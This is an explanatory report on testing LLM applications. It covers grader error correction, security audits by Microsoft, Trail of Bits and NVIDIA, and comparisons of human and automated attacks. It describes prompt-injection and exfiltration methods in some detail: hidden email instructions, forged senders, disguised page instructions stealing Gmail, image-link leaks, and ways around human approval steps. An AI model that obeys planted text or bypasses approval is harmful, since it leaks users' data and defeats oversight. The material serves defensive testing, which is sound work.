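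Panels of stronger models agree well on clear cases, but the studies below did not show that the panels were right. Owiredu-Ashley had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score every response from 1 to 5 and took the median. All three recognized the four successful attacks. Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal was outright or polite, which did not affect the count of successful attacks. No person labelled the responses, and the three models were also the targets, so each graded some of its own responses.

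Even the agreement figures need care. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, ran 45 tests against a deliberately weak model, with three graders and a fourth model to settle splits. Every test ended in a confirmed failure. Any two graders agreed on 80% to 87% of the verdicts, which sounds good until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

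Two graders that fail 97% and 90% of responses would agree about 87% of the time even if neither read anything. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was slightly below zero for every pair, between −0.05 and −0.11. Some of these percentages fit the study's 30-test pilot better than the final set of 45. Nearly every response was a failure, so the graders had few chances to show they could tell good responses from bad, and the low kappa doesn't prove they were guessing. But the high agreement is no evidence that they were accurate. A shop whose assistant usually behaves well has a similar problem, because two graders that pass every response would agree perfectly while missing every failure.

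A panel of graders is more useful for deciding which results a person should read. Khandelwal's graders split on a third of the tests about following instructions but on none of the reasoning tests. The tests that split them included requests with conflicting demands, such as a three-sentence summary that also had to be a detailed explanation. A team could send split verdicts to a developer, as long as someone also reads a few unanimous ones.

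### Correcting a failure rate for grader errors

If developers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the overall failure rate without knowing which verdicts were wrong. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The flagged responses are a mixture of real failures that the grader caught and acceptable responses that it flagged by mistake:

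observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

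Suppose a grader flags 10% of the assistant's responses and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. The true failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In a run of 3,000 responses, 200 are real failures, of which the grader catches 160 and misses 40. It also flags 140 of the 2,800 acceptable responses, for a total of 300 flags. Nearly half of the flagged responses are false alarms, even with a specificity of 0.95.

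The raw figure can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The grader in this example overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is above 20%. Raw figures therefore make a good application and a bad one look more alike than they are.

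To measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a set of responses that the grader has also judged. This calibration set does not need to contain the same share of failures as the test run, so developers can collect extra failures for it. But the grader has to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both sets.

The labels are also a sample, so they add uncertainty to the corrected rate. If the shop labels 100 real failures and 100 acceptable responses, Lee and colleagues' interval formula puts the true failure rate anywhere from 0% to about 11%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most responses are acceptable and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the shop would label four or five acceptable responses for each failure.

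The shop would get a better measure of this failure rate by skipping the grader and having its people judge 200 randomly chosen responses, with a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot replies is better. None of the seven graders they tried there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct human judgement, though a grader was accurate enough on another benchmark. The grader is still useful to the shop because it finds 160 real failures, most of which a sample of 200 would miss.

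The correction doesn't help when failures are very rare. This grader flags 5.08% of responses if the assistant fails in 0.1% of them, and 5.00% if the assistant never fails. No realistic number of labels would measure the specificity precisely enough to tell these two rates apart. Code that checks the refund tool's records can do much better because it should produce almost no false alarms.

### When the correction makes things worse

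The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the grader is than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the grader beats guessing. If it barely does, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies errors in the other numbers. An accuracy of 57% on a half-harmful set, the better of the two averages in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, corresponds to a denominator of 0.14, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes about seven points in the corrected one. The formula can even return a negative failure rate, which happens whenever the shop's grader flags fewer than 5% of responses.

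A worse problem arises when the grader's error rates differ between the things being compared, because the corrected result can then be precise but wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology exam questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging the first model's answers (the correction's denominator was 0.09, against 0.38 for the second), and the shared correction turned that difference into an apparent difference between the models.

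Fiedler also estimated the error rates separately for each model. This removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine them, correctly showed which model was ahead but put the lead at about 15 points. On mathematics questions, the grader's error rates did not differ clearly between the models, but the shared correction still produced a confident difference between two models that were practically tied.

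Fiedler's test involved exam answers, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that graders err more on some attacks than on others. Suppose the shop measures its grader on plainly worded attacks and finds the sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.95 used above. It then tests attacks in scrambled text, which draw odd replies from the assistant, and nobody notices that the specificity has dropped to 0.8. If 2% of these attacks succeed, the grader flags 21.2% of them. The correction, still using the old specificity, gives an estimated success rate of 21.6%, and the developers would spend their time on attacks that rarely work.

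The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose another type of attack makes the assistant reveal information in a form the grader rarely recognizes, so sensitivity drops to 0.2 while specificity stays at 0.95. If 20% of these attacks succeed, the grader flags 8% and the correction lowers that to 4%. The shop would rank this attack far below the scrambled text, although it succeeds ten times as often.

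The problem is subtler when an attack uses the grader's scores to choose its next step. The search favours responses that score well, including harmless ones that the grader tends to mistake for harmful. The grader's error rate can then be much higher on the selected responses than on the calibration set, even if both contain the same type of attack.

The shop therefore needs separate human labels for each main type of attack, taken from responses that the attack actually produced. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and making weaker claims when those numbers are poor. People also have to read some of the responses that the grader passed, because reading only the flagged ones cannot reveal a missed failure. The grader passed 2,700 of the 3,000 responses in the run, and 40 of those 2,700 were real failures. A developer who reads 50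 of the passed responses at random has about an even chance of finding a missed failure, and needs to read about 200 for a 95% chance.

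## What does a dedicated security team do in an audit?

Security auditors can attack any part of an application, including parts that no message to the model would reach, such as the mail server or an outdated software library.

The main documented example is Microsoft's AI Red Team, which was set up in 2018 and attacks the company's own products. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. The team's own account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, illustrates its method with five cases. Because the team chose these cases and gives no overall count of its findings, they are good evidence of what an audit can find, but not of how often it finds it.

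### Scope and rules

Suppose the shop hires an outside firm, which sends two auditors for two weeks. Before they start, both sides agree in writing on what the auditors may attack, in which version, and by what means. The shop includes the support mailbox, the assistant, its tools and the help centre. It leaves out the model supplier's and payment company's servers, because it can't authorize attacks on other companies' computers. It also forbids the auditors to deceive its staff, which makes this a penetration test rather than a full red-team engagement.

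The auditors work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers. If they come across a real customer's data, they stop and phone the shop. The developers promise not to change the copy for two weeks, so that if an attack works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the auditors know that a change to the assistant isn't the reason.

These rules also limit what the audit can show, so it helps to read a report's scope before its findings. A real fraudster might phone the shop's staff or look for a flaw in how the payment company confirms refunds, and the audit covers neither. A fraudster can also take longer than the auditors' two weeks. The shop will probably reword its system prompt soon after the audit, so the report will describe a version that customers no longer use.

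### Working backwards from the harm

The auditors next write a threat model. Microsoft's team starts with the possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it. In its experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a list of attacks.

To identify the harms, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may be unable to read encoded instructions, in which case testing it with encoded attacks is a waste of time. The same model can do much more damage when it summarises patient records than when it helps people write stories.

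The team describes every attack in the same terms. The actor is the person whom the testers imitate, the techniques are what that person does, the weakness is the flaw that lets the techniques work, and the impact is the resulting harm. Its example is an assistant that summarises email:

- Actor: a scammer.
- Technique: an email with a hidden instruction.
- Weakness: the model often can't tell the developers' instructions from the text it is supposed to summarise.
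- Impact: the user receives a malicious link, which might install harmful software or steal data.

Microsoft's team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. At the shop, the same wrongful refund could go to a fraudster, to a former employee who knows how the refund tool works, or to an honest customer whose two impatient emails each trigger a payment. The auditors would need different techniques to test each case. They have only two weeks, so they choose the routes that lead to other people's addresses and to large or repeated refunds.

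### What the auditors may see

The shop also has to decide how much to reveal to the auditors. Security testers distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditors receive | What they can do with it at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only ("black box") | The support address and an invented customer's account | Learn what an outsider could discover, at the price of time spent guessing |
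| Documentation ("grey box") | Also the system prompt, the list of tools and their permissions | Plan attacks on the refund tool from the first day |
| Source code ("white box") | Also the code and the settings | Check directly whether the refund tool verifies who placed the order, and look for passwords left in the code |

Reading the code can reveal faults that have little to do with the model. The abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk by Microsoft's team, mentions login credentials in the source code of one of the company's Copilot assistants.

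None of these levels includes access to the model's internals, which a tester would need to tune strings of characters to attack it. The shop rents its model, so it could not grant that access. This may not matter much, since Microsoft's team found that simple, hand-written techniques often work just as well.

An attacker may soon learn how a system is designed, so interface-only access may resemble a real attack less than a company expects. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes 12 months of attacks on working agents. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's design, such as the names of its tools, and the testers often got these details by asking the agent. If a stranger can learn the shop's tool names by asking in an email, the shop gains little by paying auditors to spend days finding them.

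On the other hand, an audit that begins with full documentation doesn't show whether the assistant gives that information away. The shop could get both benefits by letting the auditors work from outside for two days and then giving them access to the code.

### Reconnaissance and combined weaknesses

Attackers begin by finding out what is there, a step security testers call reconnaissance. The shop's auditors send harmless questions to the assistant, examine the technical headers of its replies, and list the file types it accepts and the services it runs on. They automate some of this work. In one example from the BlueHat India talk, Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit saved close to 160 hours of manual probing, though its grader often broke when the team tested for harmful content.

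The auditors then try to combine what they have found. A weakness that seems minor on its own may supply exactly what another attack needs. One of Microsoft's operations had three steps:

1. The testers put requests to the application in languages for which little training text exists, and learned the names of functions in its internal code.
2. They hid an instruction in content that the application would read. It led the application to write a script that called those functions.
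3. They ran the script, which sent private user data out of the system.

Testing the model alone with prompts would miss this attack, because the model by itself has no internal functions to reveal, no way to run a script and no users' data to lose. A tester who got the model to write a short script would have seen nothing alarming, since models routinely write scripts. The script did harm because the application connected it to internal functions and users' data.

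In another of Microsoft's cases, the attack exploited a flaw in conventional software rather than the model's behaviour. An application that processed videos with generative AI used an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. That version had a known server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send network requests on their behalf. Because these requests come from inside the company's network, they may reach internal systems that block requests from outside.

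The testers scanned the services the application used and prepared a malicious playlist file. A playlist can tell video software where to fetch the pieces of a video, so an attacker can put an address of their choice in it. The testers uploaded the file and checked the application's response for details of internal resources. An attacker could have used the flaw to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have.

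The flaw would have been there even if the language model had followed its instructions perfectly. Testing with more prompts would not have exposed it, because no prompt could upload that file. An ordinary scan for outdated components might have found it, which is a reason to run such scans before paying for an audit.

The shop's auditors might find a similar combination. After an earlier test failure, the developers changed the order lookup so that it returns only orders placed from the sender's email address. But anyone can put a false sender address on an email. The shop's mail server checks for this but only adds a warning, which the assistant's software ignores. An email can also name a separate address for replies, and the software sends its replies there.

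An auditor writes in Anna's name, gives the auditor's own reply address, and asks where the parcel is going. The lookup returns Anna's order, the model writes an answer containing her home address, and the software sends it to the auditor. The attack needs no special wording, and the model follows its instructions. The developers' tests passed because their connector always sent messages from the customers' real accounts.

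Whether an audit finds this depends on who does it. An auditor with a background in email security would probably try a false sender address on the first morning. A specialist in language models might spend the two weeks on the wording of messages and report that the assistant withstood them. A clean report is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the auditors' expertise and what they tried.

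### Approval steps and long sessions

Microsoft's more recent work concentrates on agents that take many steps and use many tools. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a first list of the ways such systems fail, which drew on attacks on Microsoft's own agents and on consultation within the company. The 2026 update added seven:

- a plugin or tool description from a third party that contains hostile instructions in plain language
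- a redirected goal, where the instructions look like part of the legitimate task
- an agent that claims permissions it doesn't have, to another agent that doesn't check
- text or images on a screen that mislead an agent which operates a computer through its display
- information planted early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the system's own design

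In the update, the failure that testers exploited most consistently was the evasion of human approval, which was already on the list. Many agents ask a person to confirm risky actions. The testers got round this by sending so many requests that people approved them out of habit, by influencing whether the system asked at all, and by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to need review. Several operations began with outside content and ended with stolen data or access to further systems, with no human action needed after the agent had started.

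The shop's assistant can refund up to €100 on its own, and a person has to approve anything larger. A case in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the consulting firm Kroll, suggests that the shop shouldn't rely on that approval. A retailer's customers asked for refunds by uploading a picture of the receipt. An AI agent checked the purchase, paid at once if everything matched, and sent doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the picture and got the agent to approve a refund without manual review. The approval step failed because the agent that read the attacker's picture also decided whether a person would see it.

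Microsoft recommends setting a fixed rule in code for when a person must approve an agent's action, and basing the approver's summary on the actual tool calls. An approver who reads only the agent's description may approve something different from what the agent is about to do.

Microsoft maintains that testing the model alone will not uncover these chains, the false claims of permission between agents, or the planting of information early in a session. That makes sense, since each attack needs several steps or components. It is less clear how common the attacks are, because the update uses phrases such as "very high frequency" and gives no numbers. A reader can't tell whether the testers evaded approval in half of the systems or nearly all of them.

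### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

Companies rarely have a reason to publish an audit of their own product. One exception is the audit of Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can read the page on the screen, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested these features in April 2025, before launch.

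According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the auditors first divided the product into two zones, each made up of parts that trust one another. One was the user's computer, with its browsing data and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. The other was Perplexity's servers, where the assistant's sessions ran. The auditors then looked for tools that moved data between the zones, and found that the tools for fetching pages and controlling the browser did. An attacker who could influence the assistant might therefore use these tools to steal private data.

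The auditors built five working attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Each began when the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled. The page gave the assistant some reason to open other addresses, including one that led to Gmail, where the user was already logged in. The assistant then copied what it found and submitted it as the page instructed.

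The auditors found that the assistant was more likely to comply when instructions on a page were disguised as guidance on how to summarise it, a security check, a system message, or a request from the user. Combining disguises often worked better than using one. In one attack, the first page contained a forged message from the user giving permission to share personal information, and a second page relied on that permission.

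As with the shop's refund tool, the failures were at two levels. The model treated text from a stranger's page as if its user or developers had written it. The browser let an assistant reading a stranger's page open the user's email and send the contents anywhere. Trail of Bits recommends that developers address both failures by keeping outside content separate from instructions and giving the assistant only the permissions it needs.

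The published account shows that the attacks were possible, but it gives no success rates or severity ratings. Perplexity's head of security says in a testimonial that the work helped close the gaps before launch. Trail of Bits sells audits, and both companies had an interest in presenting this one as a success.

### What audits tend to find

A few security teams have described what they find across many products. NVIDIA's AI Red Team examined dozens of applications over several years. These were most likely products the company was about to release, since the team tests systems before they reach production. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) names three findings as the most significant.

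The most serious risk is in applications that run code written by the model. A developer may allow this so that the assistant can draw a chart or do a calculation. But an attacker who can influence the model can have it write malicious code, which the application then runs. NVIDIA advises developers to let the model choose from a fixed set of permitted functions, or to run its code in an isolated environment where it can do no harm.

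Another finding is that retrieval sometimes shows users documents they have no right to see, often because the search component reads everything with one powerful account and doesn't reproduce the permissions of the original source. A second fault is that too many people can add documents. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who can send that user an email can put text into the model's input. NVIDIA admits that this is hard to prevent without making the product less useful, and the shop has the same problem.

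The third problem comes from the way applications display replies. A reply can include an image that the reader's browser fetches from another server. If an attacker gets the model to add private data to the image's web address, the browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Security researchers have known about this since 2023, and NVIDIA's team still finds it. If the shop's staff read the assistant's drafts in a web page that loads images, an attacker could use the same method in an email to obtain a customer's address, even if the staff never send the reply.

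All three are largely system-level weaknesses. This fits the experience of Microsoft's team, whose BlueHat India talk gave traditional security failures "top billing" despite the attention prompt injection receives.

*State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), from the penetration testing company Cobalt, lists SQL injection as the most common finding in 2024 tests of LLM applications, at 19.4%, with prompt injection at 11.5%. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), which uses newer data, reports a frequency of 37.6% for prompt injection. Applications may have changed that much, but testers may also have looked harder for prompt injection or started classifying other faults as prompt injection.

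### Judging severity

Auditors usually rate each finding by how much damage it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. The forged email at the shop would rate high because it exposes home addresses, requires only a customer's email address and works every time.

An attack is harder to rate when it works only sometimes. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* observes that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain, whereas testers who get a harmful response from a model may not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or which similar prompts would cause it. Repeating the prompt helps them estimate how likely the response is to recur. When Microsoft's team examined an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

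Suppose a hidden instruction in an email gets the shop's assistant to request a wrongful refund in three of 20 attempts. The observed rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. Emails cost nothing to send, and at a rate of 15%, with independent attempts, an attacker who sends 20 has a 96% chance of at least one refund. The auditors therefore shouldn't mark the finding down just because a single attempt usually fails. The rating should depend on how many attempts the shop would allow before anyone noticed.

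Who triggers the failure also matters. Microsoft's team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it. That seems right for abusive or dangerous text, since the attacker wanted it and the ordinary user didn't. It wouldn't apply to theft, where the damage comes mainly from the attacker's intention.

Cobalt's testers rated 32% of findings in AI and LLM applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. These figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cyentia analysed the data independently, but Cobalt's testers produced the ratings, and Cobalt benefits if companies believe that LLM applications need more testing.

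The percentages also don't show that LLM applications have a greater number of serious flaws. Three serious findings out of 25 give a rate of 12%, but the same three out of ten give 30%. Testers who concentrate on a new chatbot may report fewer trivial faults in the web pages around it. It is also unclear how typical the tested applications are, because companies may buy LLM tests mainly for products that worry them.

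Cobalt emphasises that the 32% figure has held for two years, but this is weaker confirmation than it sounds because the two editions probably share many of the same tests. The 2025 edition used LLM tests from 2022 to 2025, and the 2026 edition covers five years. The 2025 report also doesn't say how many LLM tests it used, describing them only as "a specific subset" of more than 16,000.

### Report, repair and retest

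The report should give the developers enough detail to repeat each attack. At the shop, the entry on forged emails would list the steps, the version and settings that the auditors tested, the weaknesses involved, the possible harm and a suggested repair. For an attack that works only sometimes, the entry should also give the number of attempts and successes. The report should also list the attacks that the assistant withstood, to help the next team avoid repeating them.

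Every test in the sample for the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) turned up at least one reportable issue, so findings alone don't show that a product is unusually bad.

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the teams that own the products repair them. The team behind the video application updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved the program into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation would limit the damage if someone later discovered another flaw in FFmpeg. The shop could do something similar by rejecting emails that fail the sender check and by sending order details only to the address on the order.

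Many serious findings in LLM applications never reach this stage. According to Cobalt's 2025 report, its customers had fixed 21% of them, compared with 69% of serious findings across all its types of test. In the 2026 data, the LLM figure rose to 38%, still the lowest for any type of test. The figure for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77%.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes the low rate mostly to faults in the models, which customers often can't repair. This is plausible for prompt injection but can't explain unfixed SQL injection, which has well-known remedies. However, Cobalt's breakdown by type covers findings of every severity and may not describe the serious ones. Customers can also reduce the harm from a fault in the model by removing the application's access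 to sensitive data, as Cobalt recommends.

Repair times are also hard to interpret. Cobalt's figure for serious LLM findings rose from 19 days to 36, and the company argues that customers have moved on from easy repairs to difficult ones. That would fit the higher share of fixed findings. But Cobalt's 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean and the later post calls it a median, so the figures may not be comparable. For high-risk findings of all kinds, Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives 39 days for the median organisation. The LLM findings that customers do repair therefore don't seem to take especially long.

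After the repairs, the auditors test again. Repeating the original attack and a few obvious variations may be enough for a flaw in ordinary code, but it isn't for prompt injection, because small changes in wording can decide whether an attack works. One of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits doesn't report how many times it tried each version, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, a developer who retested with the corrected text would have concluded that the problem was gone.

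A repair can also create a new problem, so Microsoft's team recommends several rounds of attack and repair. If the shop starts to reject every email that fails the sender check, it may shut out honest customers whose mail providers are badly configured. The retest should include a few emails from such customers.

Comet's later history shows how little an outsider can infer from a company's decision to commission an audit. After the launch, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported another indirect prompt injection in Comet. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* dates Brave's criticism to a month after Comet's debut and describes how an attacker could use a Reddit post to take over the Perplexity account of a user who asked for a summary. According to Brave, the attack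 worked because Comet passed text from the page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits had exploited the same weakness in April.

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Brave disclosed another attack in October 2025, using instructions hidden in text too faint for people to notice. Perplexity's repairs may have stopped the auditors' five attacks without removing the underlying weakness, or a later change to the browser may have brought it back. Trail of Bits advises companies to keep a library of injection techniques and run it against their systems regularly.

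## Do automated tools and human teams find the same weaknesses?

Automated tools and human teams find many of the same weaknesses, but each also finds some that the other misses. Researchers have compared the two on hacking puzzles, simulated assistants and a university's computer network. None of these comparisons used a commercial LLM application such as the shop's assistant, so applying the results to one takes some judgement.

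### Hacking puzzles with and without automation

Dreadnode, a company that makes software for attacking AI systems, runs Crucible, a free website of hacking puzzles. In many of the puzzles, a chatbot's instructions contain a secret string and an order not to reveal it. A few puzzles connect the chatbot to a database or a command line. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them, and Dreadnode supplies sample code.

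In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. They checked, for each puzzle a user tried, whether that user ever solved it.

| How the user attacked the puzzle | User-puzzle pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
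| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |

The researchers conclude that security testers should automate more. But the users chose their own method, and those who wrote a program were probably more skilled and determined than the rest.

The researchers' method of identifying automation makes this problem worse. Nobody had recorded which users ran programs, so the researchers had to infer it. They labelled sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual, and sessions of more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. They then trained a classifier on these labels, and its strongest signal was the number of messages. The classifier selected doubtful sessions for two language models to check, and a session counted as automated if either model detected signs of automation.

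Under these rules, a visitor who sends three messages and leaves counts as a manual attacker who failed. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages, while manual sessions averaged eight. The study therefore largely compares persistent attackers with people who mostly gave up early.

Users also chose which puzzles to automate, but this seems to matter less. Based on the success rates for each puzzle, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of puzzles as the automated group, almost exactly the share they did solve.

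Mixed methods may have had a lower success rate because many users wrote a program only after failing by hand, which left more of the hard cases in the mixed group. This seems likelier than human involvement making the programs less effective. Mulla and colleagues still recommend combining the methods, with people devising the strategy and programs trying out its variations. Their advice is sensible, but they base it on their reading of individual sessions rather than on the success rates.

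Successful manual attempts were faster than successful automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. The paper reports this as 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. It also cautions against reading much into the difference, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes.

Two of the sessions show what each method is good at. In one, a program sent 614 messages to a chatbot with access to a database, varying the form of its queries. In response to the last message, the chatbot refused the request but also printed the protected data. Few people would have sent that many messages. In the other session, a person recast the request as a game and got the secret after 12 messages.

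Neither method did consistently better on the puzzles that most resemble the shop's assistant, in which a model is connected to other software. On a puzzle with access to a command line, about three in four automated users succeeded, against 8% of manual ones. On a puzzle with a database, about one in four automated users succeeded, against 41% of manual ones. There were too few automated users for either result to mean much.

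Puzzles are also a limited guide to the shop. Users knew that every puzzle had a solution, and the website confirmed when they had found it. The shop's developers don't know whether the refund tool has a flaw, and their grader may not recognise one. The puzzles ran mostly on models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. "Automation" on Crucible meant a program that somebody had written or adapted for one puzzle, which is closer to a security specialist with a script than to a scan that runs whenever a developer changes the system prompt. The study therefore gives the shop no reason to replace its auditors with such a scan.

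### The same defences under stored, adaptive and human attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides a better-controlled comparison. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, and others filter the model's input or plant a hidden check that an injection would disturb. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed sets of attacks or automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

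The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, which they revised based on how each defence behaved. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

Their tests on AgentDojo are the most relevant to the shop. AgentDojo is a simulated workplace for testing indirect injection against an assistant that handles email, chat and travel bookings. The stored attack was a template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack was a search in which a language model kept rewriting the injected text, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two models, with and without protection.

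| Protection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini passed every stored test without protection, but the search still succeeded against it in three scenarios out of four. A developer who ran only the stored attack would have seen no difference between the unprotected model and the filtered one. The filter helped against the search, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

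For the human attacks, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and cash prizes. The competition and the search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a defence with a model. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%). At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, including the nine where the search failed.

This is the clearest measurement of overlap between human and automated attacks on language models, but it compares one run of the search with the best result from up to several hundred people. The researchers think repeated runs would have raised the search's score considerably. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and they weren't told whether they faced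 a defence, or which one.

The shop will hire two auditors and shouldn't expect them to find every injection that 500 competitors would. A well-designed automated search might find as many as the auditors do. The result for stored attacks is clearer, since an assistant that withstands a collection of them may still fail against anyone who reads its replies and tries again.

The researchers left out defences in which the application decides what actions to take before it reads any outside text. With this defence, planted text could not have changed those actions in most of their scenarios, so the attack would have failed. The design suits only some tasks, because an application such as the shop's assistant has to read an email to determine whether a refund is due. Where the design is possible, it removes a weakness that testers would otherwise have to keep looking for.

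### Harms that nobody listed

Crucible's users and the competition's participants all knew what they were trying to achieve. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that this makes automation look better than it is. An automated attacker searches for harms that people listed beforehand, and searching harder can't reveal what the list is missing. He compares this with a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud. Experts had concentrated on the mathematics of the banks' encryption, while almost all the fraud exploited faulty installation, mistakes in use and careless procedures.

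The shop's list could easily have such a gap. Suppose a couple share an email address, and one of them orders a new door lock before leaving a violent partner. The partner writes from the shared address to ask what is on its way. The address matches the order, so the assistant politely tells the partner about the lock. No rule in the developers' description forbids this, so no generated test would count it as a failure. Someone who has worked in customer service or with victims of abuse might think of it at once.

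In a small experiment, Gaikwad also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 75 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A classifier classified none of the English responses as unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 responses in the other languages (9.3%). No native speaker checked the classifications, and some of the difference may come from the translations or from classifier errors.

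Gaikwad's experiment supports only part of his argument. Once he had chosen the languages, software did the rest in about two hours on a laptop, so the gap came from the instructions people gave the software, not from automation itself. An auditor who speaks only English would have the same gap, which is why Gaikwad wants evaluators from the places where people use the systems.

Automated attacks can also be narrow within the list they are given. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes many of them as "strong but narrow" because each searches for a single class of jailbreak. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that existing methods with higher success rates covered a smaller range of topics. One would expect this from a tool rewarded only for successes, since it will keep repeating whatever worked. Both papers propose tools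 that also reward variety. Developers who use a simpler tool can read its successful attacks to check whether they are all versions of the same trick.

### AI agents as security testers

An AI agent can make some of the choices about where to look for weaknesses. The attack agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built at Dreadnode chooses and runs the attacks itself. In their trial against Llama Scout, it pursued 68 goals with 674 attacks in about three hours. But the goals came from ready-made collections about harmful content and bias, so the agent didn't have to decide what might go wrong.

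The reported success rate of 85% also overstates how often the attacks worked. The results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so only 59.5% of the attacks succeeded completely. The 85% appears to be the number of "findings", 573, divided by the number of attacks. If so, it counts 152 refusals as successes because the judge model rated them as low-severity findings. Kimi K2 both wrote and judged the attacks.

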